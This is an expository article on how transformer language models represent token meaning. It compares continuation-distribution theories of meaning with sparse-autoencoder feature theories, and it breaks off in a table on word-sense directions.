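# Token meaning in language models as likely continuations and active sparse features

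## How a language model represents a token and predicts what follows

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. Researchers describe what a word means inside a model in two ways, both of which start from the same computation. Some identify the meaning with the text that the model treats as likely to follow, and others with a small set of internal properties that are active while the model processes the word.

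### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. The sentence "She walked to the bank to fish." has eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The prefix at a token is the text up to and including that token, so the prefix at "bank" is "She walked to the bank".

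Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and most are decoder-only, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers. The model also encodes each token's position in the text. The simplest designs do this by adding a second vector for the position.

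From there on, each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, while the stream itself does no computing. A model stacks from a dozen to a hundred or so blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

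Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads, and each head turns every stream vector into a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", a head compares the query at "bank" with the key of every token in the prefix, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

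Here $i$ is the position of "bank", $j$ runs over the positions up to and including it, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give a sentence about someone who walks along a pond and notices a tree "along the bank". There, a head can carry information from "pond" into the stream at "bank", indicating that "bank" means the side of the water. The words "She walked to the" don't provide similar information about which meaning is intended.

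The MLP then processes each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. A common view is that attention passes information between tokens and the MLPs bring in new information, but the exact role of each layer is still an open question (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*).

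After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector $h$ at "bank" by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which is often just the embedding table turned on its side. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $u$ into probabilities:

$$u = W_U h, \qquad P(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If "all" comes next, the model runs again on the longer prefix and assigns 0.77 to "the". The probability of the two-word continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and the same multiplication extends to continuations of any length. All the continuations of a prefix that are plausible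 under the model, each weighted by its probability, can be called the completion cloud, though this is not an established technical term.

### What the state at "bank" can contain

The sums in the attention formula stop at position $i$. In practice, the model computes scores for all pairs of tokens at once, then applies a mask that sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it.

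In a decoder-only model, later words cannot change the state at "bank", so it is the same in "She walked to the bank to fish" as in "She walked to the bank to deposit a cheque". A human reader can reinterpret "bank" on reaching "fish", but the model can only combine the two words at "fish" and the positions after it. A researcher looking for the riverside sense would need to look at those positions rather than at "bank". Jurafsky and Martin make a similar point with the prefix "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide". They suggest that the representation at "it" might have aspects of both the chicken and the road.

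The state also has to both record the current token and supply the prediction of the next one. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the earlier blocks and usually the following token in the highest ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token. The two purposes overlap even in the simplest case Elhage and colleagues consider, a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, this model can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every full-sized transformer also contains this direct path from embedding to output, as one term in a much longer sum.

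The probabilities at "bank" depend on the whole prefix, not just that word. A prefix's continuation breadth is how many different continuations it leaves open. Measuring what "bank" itself adds requires a comparison with the prediction after "She walked to the". A word's usage breadth is how varied its occurrences are across a corpus. A word with many uses can easily end a prefix that leaves very few continuations open.

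The idea that patterns of text could capture meaning goes back to the distributional hypothesis of the 1950s, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. A reader who does not know the word "difficult", but often sees both it and "hard" near "decision" and "steep hill", can guess that the two words have similar meanings. *Distributional Semantics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes large language models as a generalization of this approach.

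### Features as directions

The other description of meaning needs a way to find internal properties in the residual stream, which in a large model is a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers. A feature, in this literature, is a property that the model itself represents and uses, such as "this text is about money". The linear representation hypothesis holds that many features correspond to directions in the vector space. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the form that most work on the subject assumes:

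$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the state $x$ is a constant $b$ plus a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a non-negative number $f_i$ that measures how strongly the feature is present. The classic evidence comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) expect the features themselves to be nonlinear functions of the text, and only the step from features to $x$ is linear.

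A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, and a model presumably needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent features with directions that are *almost* at right angles. High-dimensional spaces have plenty of these. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, where zero is a right angle. Because the angles aren't exact, one active feature looks like a faint activation of many others. This interference is manageable if each feature is rarely active, since any two features are then rarely active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the noise.

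Elhage and colleagues tested this on tiny networks that had to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, did the same when the features were always active. When the features became rare, it began storing extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks, and some researchers now argue that the field has overstated it.

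Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Sparse autoencoders

To pull the features apart again, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, separate network that takes in an activation vector from the language model and tries to rebuild it from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

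$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$ that is mostly zeros. The decoder adds up the matching columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so those columns play the part of the directions $d_i$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for sparsity:

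$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The second term is the sum of all the activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Each unit in $f$ is called a latent. Bolik and colleagues use "feature" for what the model operates on and "latent" for what the SAE has learned. The distinction matters because the loss doesn't guarantee that the two match.

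The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues expanded a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. They used a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so a list of active latents can leave out much of what the model uses.

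The number of latents active at one token is the SAE's L0 at that token. The penalty above does not control L0 directly, because it depends on the size of activations as well as their number. Suppose a single latent with a direction of length one should have the value 5. Minimising $(5-a)^2 + \lambda a$ gives $a = 5 - \lambda/2$, so the SAE's activations are systematically too small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this shrinkage with a JumpReLU function, which sets values below a latent's own threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The penalty becomes $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$, a count of active latents. A count does not change smoothly, so ordinary gradient training cannot adjust the thresholds, and the team estimates the gradient from activations close to the thresholds.

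Gao and colleagues' top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the rest to zero and drops the sparsity penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others.

| SAE type | A latent is active when its input is | L0 at each token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above zero | varies |
| JumpReLU | above the latent's own learned threshold | varies |
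| Top-k | among the $k$ largest at that token | fixed at $k$ |
| BatchTopK | among the largest in the batch | varies around a fixed average |

Both main designs are still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses top-k SAEs to study reasoning, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as well as top-k SAEs or slightly better.

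The difference in L0 matters much more for describing a token. A top-k SAE with $k = 64$ assigns 64 latents to "bank" and 64 to "the", so the count gives no information about either word. Bolik and colleagues point out that when a new latent switches on in a top-k SAE, another has to switch off, even if the property it represents is still present. The count in a JumpReLU SAE can vary, but it depends partly on training. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adding strong noise to JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256 lowered the actual L0 to 203 in one case and 122 in another.

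Bolik and colleagues call the set of latents active at a token its signature. For a word that spans several tokens, the signature is every latent active on at least one of them. Some latents in a signature are uninformative. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents that fire on more than 10% of all tokens tend to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents, but they will appear in many signatures because they fire so often.

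### Two descriptions of "bank"

The table shows what the two descriptions might look like for the prefix "She walked to the bank". All of its entries are invented examples.

| Continuation | Probability | Active latent, with a researcher's label | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to deposit" | 0.09 | 4182: financial institution | 6.1 |
| "to withdraw" | 0.07 | 977: destination of a journey | 4.4 |
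| "on the corner" | 0.04 | 20310: edge of a river or lake | 1.9 |
| "of the river" | 0.04 | 655: singular noun after "the" | 1.7 |
| "and sat down" | 0.03 | 12048: everyday errands | 0.8 |
| all others | 0.73 | 59 others | below 0.8 |

The rows do not correspond to each other. The continuations are ordinary text, but the latents are only numbered units until someone reads the passages that activate them and labels them. The signature lists the 64 active latents but not their activations, so it would stay the same if "edge of a river or lake" rose from 1.9 to 6 and "financial institution" fell to 1, though the likely continuations could change a great deal. The two lists also come from different points in the computation. An SAE usually takes its input from a middle or late layer, and later layers can still bring in information from "She" and "walked" before the model produces its probabilities.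 Researchers can also use methods called lenses to translate a middle-layer state into vocabulary tokens.

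## Theories that identify meaning with the distribution of continuations

If the meaning of a prefix is the text that could follow it, two prefixes mean the same thing when the same text could follow both. Automata theorists, who study simple abstract machines that read strings of symbols, have used this idea since the 1950s to work out how much information a machine has to store.

Take a machine that reads a string of a's and b's and accepts it if the number of a's is even. After "ab" or "bbaaa", the string needs an odd number of further a's, so any continuation that completes one of these prefixes also completes the other. The machine can discard everything else about what it has read. In symbols, if $L$ is the set of strings that the machine accepts:

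$$u \sim v \iff \text{for every continuation } t,\;\; ut \in L \text{ exactly when } vt \in L$$

This relation sorts all prefixes into classes, and the smallest machine that recognises $L$ has one state for each class. The two states here are "even so far" and "odd so far". Each state corresponds to a set of possible continuations.

A language model assigns probabilities to continuations instead of accepting or rejecting them. The statistical counterpart of a machine state is a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of a sequence that keeps everything relevant to predicting the rest. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, so heads-heads-tails is equivalent to tails-heads-heads. Zhang and Li (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, found that transformers encode such summaries in settings where theory identifies the right one. In ordinary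 English text, however, two different prefixes almost never get identical probabilities for every continuation, so a usable theory needs degrees of similarity.

### Meaning as trajectories

Liu, Trager and colleagues, in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, turned the idea into a method for real language models. They represent a text $s$ as a function $M_s$, which takes any continuation $t$ and returns a score. They call the continuations trajectories. For a trajectory of $m$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_m$:

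$$M_s(t) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid s\, a_1 \ldots a_{i-1})\right)^{1/m}$$

Without the exponent, this would be the probability of the continuation. The exponent turns it into the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long continuations aren't penalized for their length. The continuation "all the" after "So long and thanks for" has a probability of about 0.34, and its score is the square root of that, or 0.58. If $M_u$ and $M_v$ are the same function, every continuation has the same score after $u$ as after $v$, as with two prefixes that put a machine in the same state.

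The whole function is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) similarly notes that using a standard language model to calculate exactly how likely the rest of a text is to have some property would require going through exponentially many continuations.

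Liu and colleagues therefore use a sample. To compare $u$ and $v$, they have the model write 20 trajectories after each text, up to 20 tokens long, and then score all 40 trajectories after both texts. The distance is the average difference between the logarithms of the two scores, where $T_u$ and $T_v$ are the two sets of $n$ trajectories:

$$d(u,v) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t \,\in\, T_u \sqcup T_v} \big|\log M_u(t) - \log M_v(t)\big|$$

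One of the paper's examples compares "The man used a sword to slice a plastic bottle" with "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword". To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a trajectory about pouring water into the bottle scores 0.30 after the first sentence and 0.25 after the second. The log scores differ by 0.18, and this difference is included in the average. If the same trajectory scores only 0.05 after "A man is playing a flute", the difference from the first sentence is 1.79. The method does not measure how likely $v$ is to follow $u$, because a sentence can easily follow another without meaning the same thing.

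The main test was semantic textual similarity, measured on seven benchmarks in which people rated how similar two texts are. The table gives the average correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories | Falcon-7B | 65.7 |
| Trajectories | LLaMA-33B | 66.6 |
| Likelihood of one text given the other | Falcon-7B | 47.5 |
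| Likelihood of both texts joined together | Falcon-7B | 33.5 |
| Next-token probabilities, averaged over the text | Falcon-7B | 24.5 |
| Next-token probabilities at the end of the text | Falcon-7B | 22.4 |
| Average of an encoder's internal states | ST5, 11 billion parameters | 58.0 |
| Embeddings with extra training for comparing sentences | SimCSE-BERT | 76.3 |

These were good results in 2024 for a method that needs no prompt and no extra training, though specially trained embeddings did better. The models are now old, and the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Liu and colleagues chose the distance and the sampling settings using human ratings from one of the seven benchmarks, though they tuned on a separate part of its data.

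The most useful comparison for a theory of token meaning is between the trajectory method, which scores 65.7, and a method that uses only the next token, which scores 22.4. Both use Falcon-7B's predictions after the same texts. Words such as "The" are often the most likely next token whatever came before, which may help explain the lower score. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the next-token method also measures similarity differently, by the angle between two lists of probabilities. Still, in separate tests of the trajectory method, the correlation generally rose with longer trajectories, so much of the information seems to lie beyond the next token.

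The trajectories also have to suit the texts being compared. When the team instead used the same 20 trajectories for every pair, taken from randomly chosen sentences, the correlation on one benchmark's validation data fell from 74.7 to 49.4. With 40 trajectories, it was 53.3. The trajectories that distinguish two texts are mostly ones that at least one of the texts makes likely.

*Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024) shows that the distance is a special case of a more general measure, which compares two things by the descriptions that fit them. Continuations serve as the descriptions. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested a related idea on a newer model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-14B. They gave it 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They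 averaged its final-layer states over the 128 tokens it wrote, then checked whether captions with similar averages belonged to images that a separate vision model treated as similar. The agreement was 0.410 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.184 when they averaged over the tokens of the prompt instead.

The caption was the same in both cases, so writing a continuation made information about the scene easier to recover. This supports the trajectory theory only indirectly, because Wang and colleagues measured internal states along a single continuation, not the probabilities of many. The instruction to imagine the scene also steered the model towards describing it.

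### Entailment and broader terms

Some relations between meanings have a direction. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", but not the reverse. A distance cannot express this, because it is the same in both directions.

Liu and colleagues handle direction by treating $M_u$ and $M_v$ as soft sets of continuations. The overlap of the two sets, written $M_u \wedge M_v$, gives each continuation the lower of its two scores. If $u$ entails $v$, they expect the set for $v$ to lie mostly inside the set for $u$, because anything that follows logically from $v$ also follows from $u$. For example, "Therefore, I can't sleep" works after either sentence about the dog. Exceptions include "The dog's name is Spot", which doesn't work after a sentence about Cody. The argument depends on logical consequences being common enough among continuations to outweigh these exceptions. Liu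 and colleagues therefore predict that $u$ entails $v$ if the overlap is closer to $M_v$ than to $M_u$.

With the distance above, this turns out to be simpler than it looks. The overlap appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out:

$$\sum_t \big(\log M_v - \log (M_u \wedge M_v)\big) < \sum_t \big(\log M_u - \log (M_u \wedge M_v)\big) \iff \sum_t \log M_v < \sum_t \log M_u$$

The test compares how highly the pooled trajectories score on average after each sentence, and picks the sentence with the higher average as the entailing one. With Falcon-7B, it identified the direction of entailment correctly for 65.7% of pairs from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. Guessing would give 50%, and the better of two simple likelihood baselines got 59.3%.

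That is evidence of some connection between continuations and entailment, but it does not necessarily support the reasoning behind the test. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) examined a different theory, by Merrill and colleagues, of how entailment should affect the probability that two sentences occur together. A test based on the theory performed well above chance across many datasets and models, but only when its prediction was reversed. The paper suggests that the theory did not account for how often people write redundant sentences, for example when they explain something.

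For single words, Liu and colleagues use the text on both sides. The representation of a word $u$ becomes a function of a left context $s$ and a right context $t$:

$$M_u(s,t) = M(s\,u\,t)$$

A language model generates text only from left to right, so it can't easily produce text that would fit before a given word. For each word, the team instead took up to 100 paragraphs containing it from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then tested whether the overlap method could tell which of two words was the broader term, or hypernym. "Animal" can usually replace "dog", as in "The dog is barking", but "dog" can't always replace "animal". The pattern reverses in general statements such as "Any dog is an animal", which stays true when the narrower term "German Shepherd" replaces "dog".

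The method was right for 63% to 68% of 166 word pairs, depending on the model. The gap between the best and worst models was nine pairs, and GPT-2, the smallest, did better than LLaMA-13B. Word frequency may also confound the results. The score includes the probability of the word itself, and the test labels the higher-scoring word as the broader one, so a common word has an advantage whatever it means.

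### Meaning as a map from a text to its extensions

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An Enriched Category Theory of Language*, reach a similar view through category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the arrows between them. Their objects are texts. An arrow runs from $x$ to $y$ if $y$ contains $x$, and it is labeled with $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that $x$ extends to $y$. These probabilities make the category "enriched". In their example, the arrow from "red" to "red firetruck" is labeled 0.02, the arrow to "red idea" is labeled 0.00001, and "blue sky" gets 0 because it doesn't contain "red".

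Probabilities multiply along a chain of arrows. If "red" extends to "red firetruck" with a probability of 0.02, and "red firetruck" extends to "red firetruck arrived" with an invented probability of 0.1, then "red" extends to "red firetruck arrived" with a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

| From | to "red" | to "red firetruck" | to "red firetruck arrived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
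| "red firetruck" | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "red firetruck arrived" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bradley and colleagues propose that the meaning of a text is its entire row, extended to cover every text in the language. To compare two meanings, they divide one row by the other, column by column, and keep the smallest result, capped at 1. When the "red" row is divided by the "red firetruck" row, the first column requires division by zero, which counts as 1. The second column gives 0.02/1 and the third gives 0.002/0.1, both equal to 0.02. The smallest result is 0.02, the number on the original arrow. Dividing the other way gives a smallest result of 0, because "red firetruck" never extends to "red".

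The enriched Yoneda lemma guarantees this match for any collection of texts, so replacing texts with their rows loses no information about how they are related. Rows can also be combined in ways that texts can't. Taking the higher of two entries in each column gives something like "red or blue", and taking the lower gives something like "red and blue", which is the same operation as taking the overlap of two trajectory sets. Rows also support a form of implication. In a simplified version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains both "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". This implication does not hold in the context of "ruby".

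The lemma also implies that if neither of two texts contains the other, comparing their rows gives 0, because the arrows between them carry 0. By this measure, "red firetruck" is as unrelated to "red fire engine" as it is to "blue sky". *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (Fabregat-Hernández, Palanca and Botti, 2025) applies the account to single words and interprets the smallest ratio between two rows as how interchangeable the words are, but by its definitions this ratio is 0 for any two different words. The trajectory method avoids the problem by comparing only what comes after each text, so "arrived" counts as the same continuation of "red firetruck" and "red fire engine".

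Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, derive the probabilities from a particular language model by multiplying its next-token probabilities, which Bradley and colleagues did not do. A text now has arrows only to texts that begin with it, so "red" has an arrow to "red firetruck", but "firetruck" no longer does. "Green" has arrows to both "green lantern" and "green salad", which have no arrow between them.

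Their construction also allows a strict definition of the completion cloud. The "red" row in the table adds up to 1.022, so it can't be a probability distribution. The total is too high because the row includes "red" itself and counts "red firetruck arrived" both separately and as part of "red firetruck". Bradley and Vigneaux prove that the probabilities add up to exactly 1 over the texts that cannot grow further, because the model has produced its end marker or the text has reached a maximum length. The continuations in a completion cloud are therefore these finished or cut-off texts, except those too unlikely to matter. A phrase such as "to deposit" after "She walked to the bank" stands for all the continuations that begin with it. Each trajectory in Liu and colleagues' method is a random draw from a cloud whose continuations are at most 20 tokens long.

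The same probabilities can be converted into distances by taking $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$. The distance from "red" to "red firetruck" is 3.9, and the distance in the other direction is infinite. *Directed Metric Structures arising in Large Language Models* (2024) develops this asymmetric geometry, and Bradley and Vigneaux use it to define an overall size for a space of texts. This size depends on the entropy of the model's predictions.

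### The view that only complete sentences have meanings

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, also define meaning through equivalence, but they reject most of what the previous accounts have in common. For them, a meaning is a class of complete sentences that some procedure treats as equivalent, even if the sentences share no words. Tokens and incomplete sentences have no meaning on this account, although one can give an incomplete sentence such as "She walked to the bank" a provisional meaning by ending it there.

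The procedure for deciding which sentences are equivalent has to come from outside the text, for example from human annotators. A model that has only learned to predict text will group together inputs with similar next-token probabilities, but Soatto and colleagues do not count this grouping as meaning. They argue that there is "no meaning to be found in a pre-trained LLM", because once a sentence is complete there are no more tokens to predict.

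Tian Yu Liu and Stefano Soatto co-wrote both this paper and the trajectory paper, which extracts what it calls meaning representations from the same kind of model. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In the trajectory experiments, the model still has a next sentence to predict after a complete one, because end markers usually close a whole document rather than a sentence. The experiments also rely on human ratings to show that the resulting distances are related to meaning. Soatto and colleagues deny that the model's own predictions could show this without people.

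### Whether the distribution belongs to the word

The distribution of continuations depends on the whole prefix. In "She walked to the bank", changing "She" to "The otter" might alter the distribution more than changing "bank" to "shore". It therefore seems wrong to call this distribution the meaning of "bank".

One reply is to use the two-sided function $M(s\,u\,t)$, which does belong to the word. It corresponds to a stricter equivalence in automata theory, under which two strings are equivalent only if they are interchangeable whatever text comes before and after them. But this function describes the word in general. It combines the river and loan senses of "bank" and doesn't show which one applies in a particular sentence.

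Another reply is to define a word's meaning as the change it makes to the distribution of continuations, so the meaning of "bank" here is the difference between the distributions before and after the word. Bradley and colleagues connect their theory to dynamic semantics, a school of linguistics whose slogan is "meaning is context change potential". *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* gives an example: replacing "employee" with "coach" in a prefix makes "season" and "game" more likely later in the text. A hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, gives almost the same next-token probabilities for both prefixes.

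This answers the objection better, but it changes the theory. The meaning of a token is now a relation between two distributions over continuations, and someone has to choose the second one. Comparing "bank" with no word will give a different result from comparing it with "shop".

### Paraphrases that invite different continuations

If meaning is the distribution of continuations, texts with the same meaning should have the same continuations. Mahadevan (2025) points out in *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* that "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" should get the same next-token probabilities from a language model but usually do not. The example is not ideal because "wrote" can also be followed by "to his cousin", so the two phrases differ slightly in meaning.

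A full stop at the end of "The dog ate the bone" hardly matters to human readers, but it changes the likely continuations and so the measured meaning. After the full stop, the next word probably starts with a capital letter, and without it the sentence may carry on. Liu and colleagues therefore added any missing full stops to their test sentences. When they left them out, the average correlation fell from 65.7 to 60.1 for Falcon-7B and from 49.3 to 41.8 for GPT-2.

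Several replies try to make the theory less sensitive to wording. Mahadevan discusses nearest-neighbour language models, which store the contexts in their training text and the word that followed each one. These models mix their own prediction with the words that followed the most similar stored contexts, which should bring paraphrases closer together. Mahadevan also proposes, without experiments, treating paraphrases as "weakly equivalent", using tools from homotopy theory, the mathematics of shapes that can deform into one another. *All or None* (2024) instead relaxes the definition of a paraphrase. Two questions can count as paraphrases if the log-odds between two answers to the first always match the log-odds between two answers to the second, up to a constant factor. The two pairs of answers can be different words, such as "yes" and "no" for one question and "true" and "false" for the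 other.

The most practical reply is to steer the continuations. When Liu and colleagues added "This sentence implies" to the end of each text, the average correlation for LLaMA-13B rose from 65.3 to 77.8, slightly above that of the specially trained SimCSE-BERT. They had a similar problem with LLaVA, a model that accepts both images and text, because it described pictures but continued captions in unpredictable ways. Asking for a description in both cases raised the correlation with human ratings of image and caption pairs from 57.1 to 67.6.

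These gains suggest that ordinary continuations mix a text's content with its style, format and likely setting. Each of the replies therefore depends on a choice about which differences between continuations should count, and the distribution itself does not determine that choice.

### Whether predicting text can fix reference

A completion cloud relates texts to other texts, so according to this objection, someone could know every continuation of "The dog is barking" and still not know what a dog is. Bender and Koller (2020) made an influential version of the argument, defining meaning as a relation between language and intentions outside it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, similarly distinguish language as people use it from the inert strings of symbols stored on hard drives and in books. Liu and colleagues themselves cautiously call $M_s$ a "syntactic meaning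 representation".

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes two kinds of semantics that critics can conflate when they raise the objection. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and the world. Continuations are a natural source of inferential semantics, and Søgaard thinks few critics would deny it to language models, which can draw inferences about text they have not memorised.

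The case for reference relies on alignment. Researchers have matched words across languages without example translations by aligning the geometry of two sets of word vectors. The distances from the vector for "dog" to the vectors for "cat" and "table" follow a pattern that recurs in other languages, in vision models and, to some extent, in recordings of brain activity. Søgaard argues that such matching would be impossible if models learned only relations between texts. This supports what Søgaard calls weak reference, a link from words to some other representation of the world, rather than strong reference, a link to the world itself.

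Even if the argument works, it doesn't fully defend the continuation theory, because most of this evidence concerns vectors inside models, not their predictions. A full defense would need to show that distances between completion clouds follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues took a step toward this by finding agreement between generated text and images, although they too used internal states.

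Søgaard also describes two models that both predict "door" after "Benny slams the". One has learned that people slam doors, and the other has only learned to associate doors with Benny. Their predictions for this prefix are the same, but only the first seems to have understood "slams". Other prefixes would expose the difference, such as one in which Anna slams something or Benny eats something. A defender of the theory can therefore say that meaning lies in the predictions across many prefixes, which is a form of holism, but must then give up the idea that the cloud at one token is enough.

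Some philosophers think that reference depends on neither predictions nor internal geometry. On their externalist view, a name refers to a person because of a chain of use that leads back to that person, and a language model can join the chain through its training text. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, take the internalist side in replying to one such argument. Søgaard objects that externalism on its own is too permissive, since it would credit a model with understanding even if the model had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. He proposes a mixture, in which a model's internal structure can fix the meaning of colour words, while proper names depend more on the chain of use. Two people called Benny could have identical completion clouds after "Benny slams the", and on this view the cloud would not determine which of them the name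 refers to.

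## Theories that build a word's meaning from sparse features

A completion cloud belongs to a whole prefix, so it is hard to say what one word contributes. Sparse features define a word's meaning in context more directly, as the combination of features active in the model's state at that word. "King" might combine *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*. Context changes this combination. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* and *dangerous* from the state at "lion" and add *cuddly*.

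Grindrod, who gives both examples, calls this the feature composition view. It resembles Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor's 1963 theory, in which word meanings break down into more basic ones, such as "bachelor" into "unmarried" and "man". Parts in that theory are usually either present or absent, whereas every feature here has a strength, the $f_i$ in the formula $x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. The formula only describes vectors. It becomes a theory of meaning if the directions $d_i$ stand for units of meaning, but whether they do is disputed.

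### Word senses as sums of vectors

The technique is older than SAEs. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Suppose someone labelled every "tie" in a corpus as either a garment or a drawn match, and trained a separate vector for each sense. Under a simple statistical model of text, Arora and colleagues proved that the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately the average of the two, weighted by the number of times each sense occurs ($n_1$ and $n_2$):

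$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\,v_{\text{garment}} + \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,v_{\text{match}}$$

To test this, they created artificial ambiguous words by merging random pairs of real words and retraining. With 10 merged pairs, the predicted vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the trained ones. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still at least 0.75.

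They then used sparse coding to recover senses without labels. This method finds about 2,000 directions such that every word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. An SAE's decoder also computes a weighted sum of directions. The table shows the five directions for "tie", each with some of the words closest to it.

| Direction | Closest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat |
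| 2 | season, teams, winning |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo |

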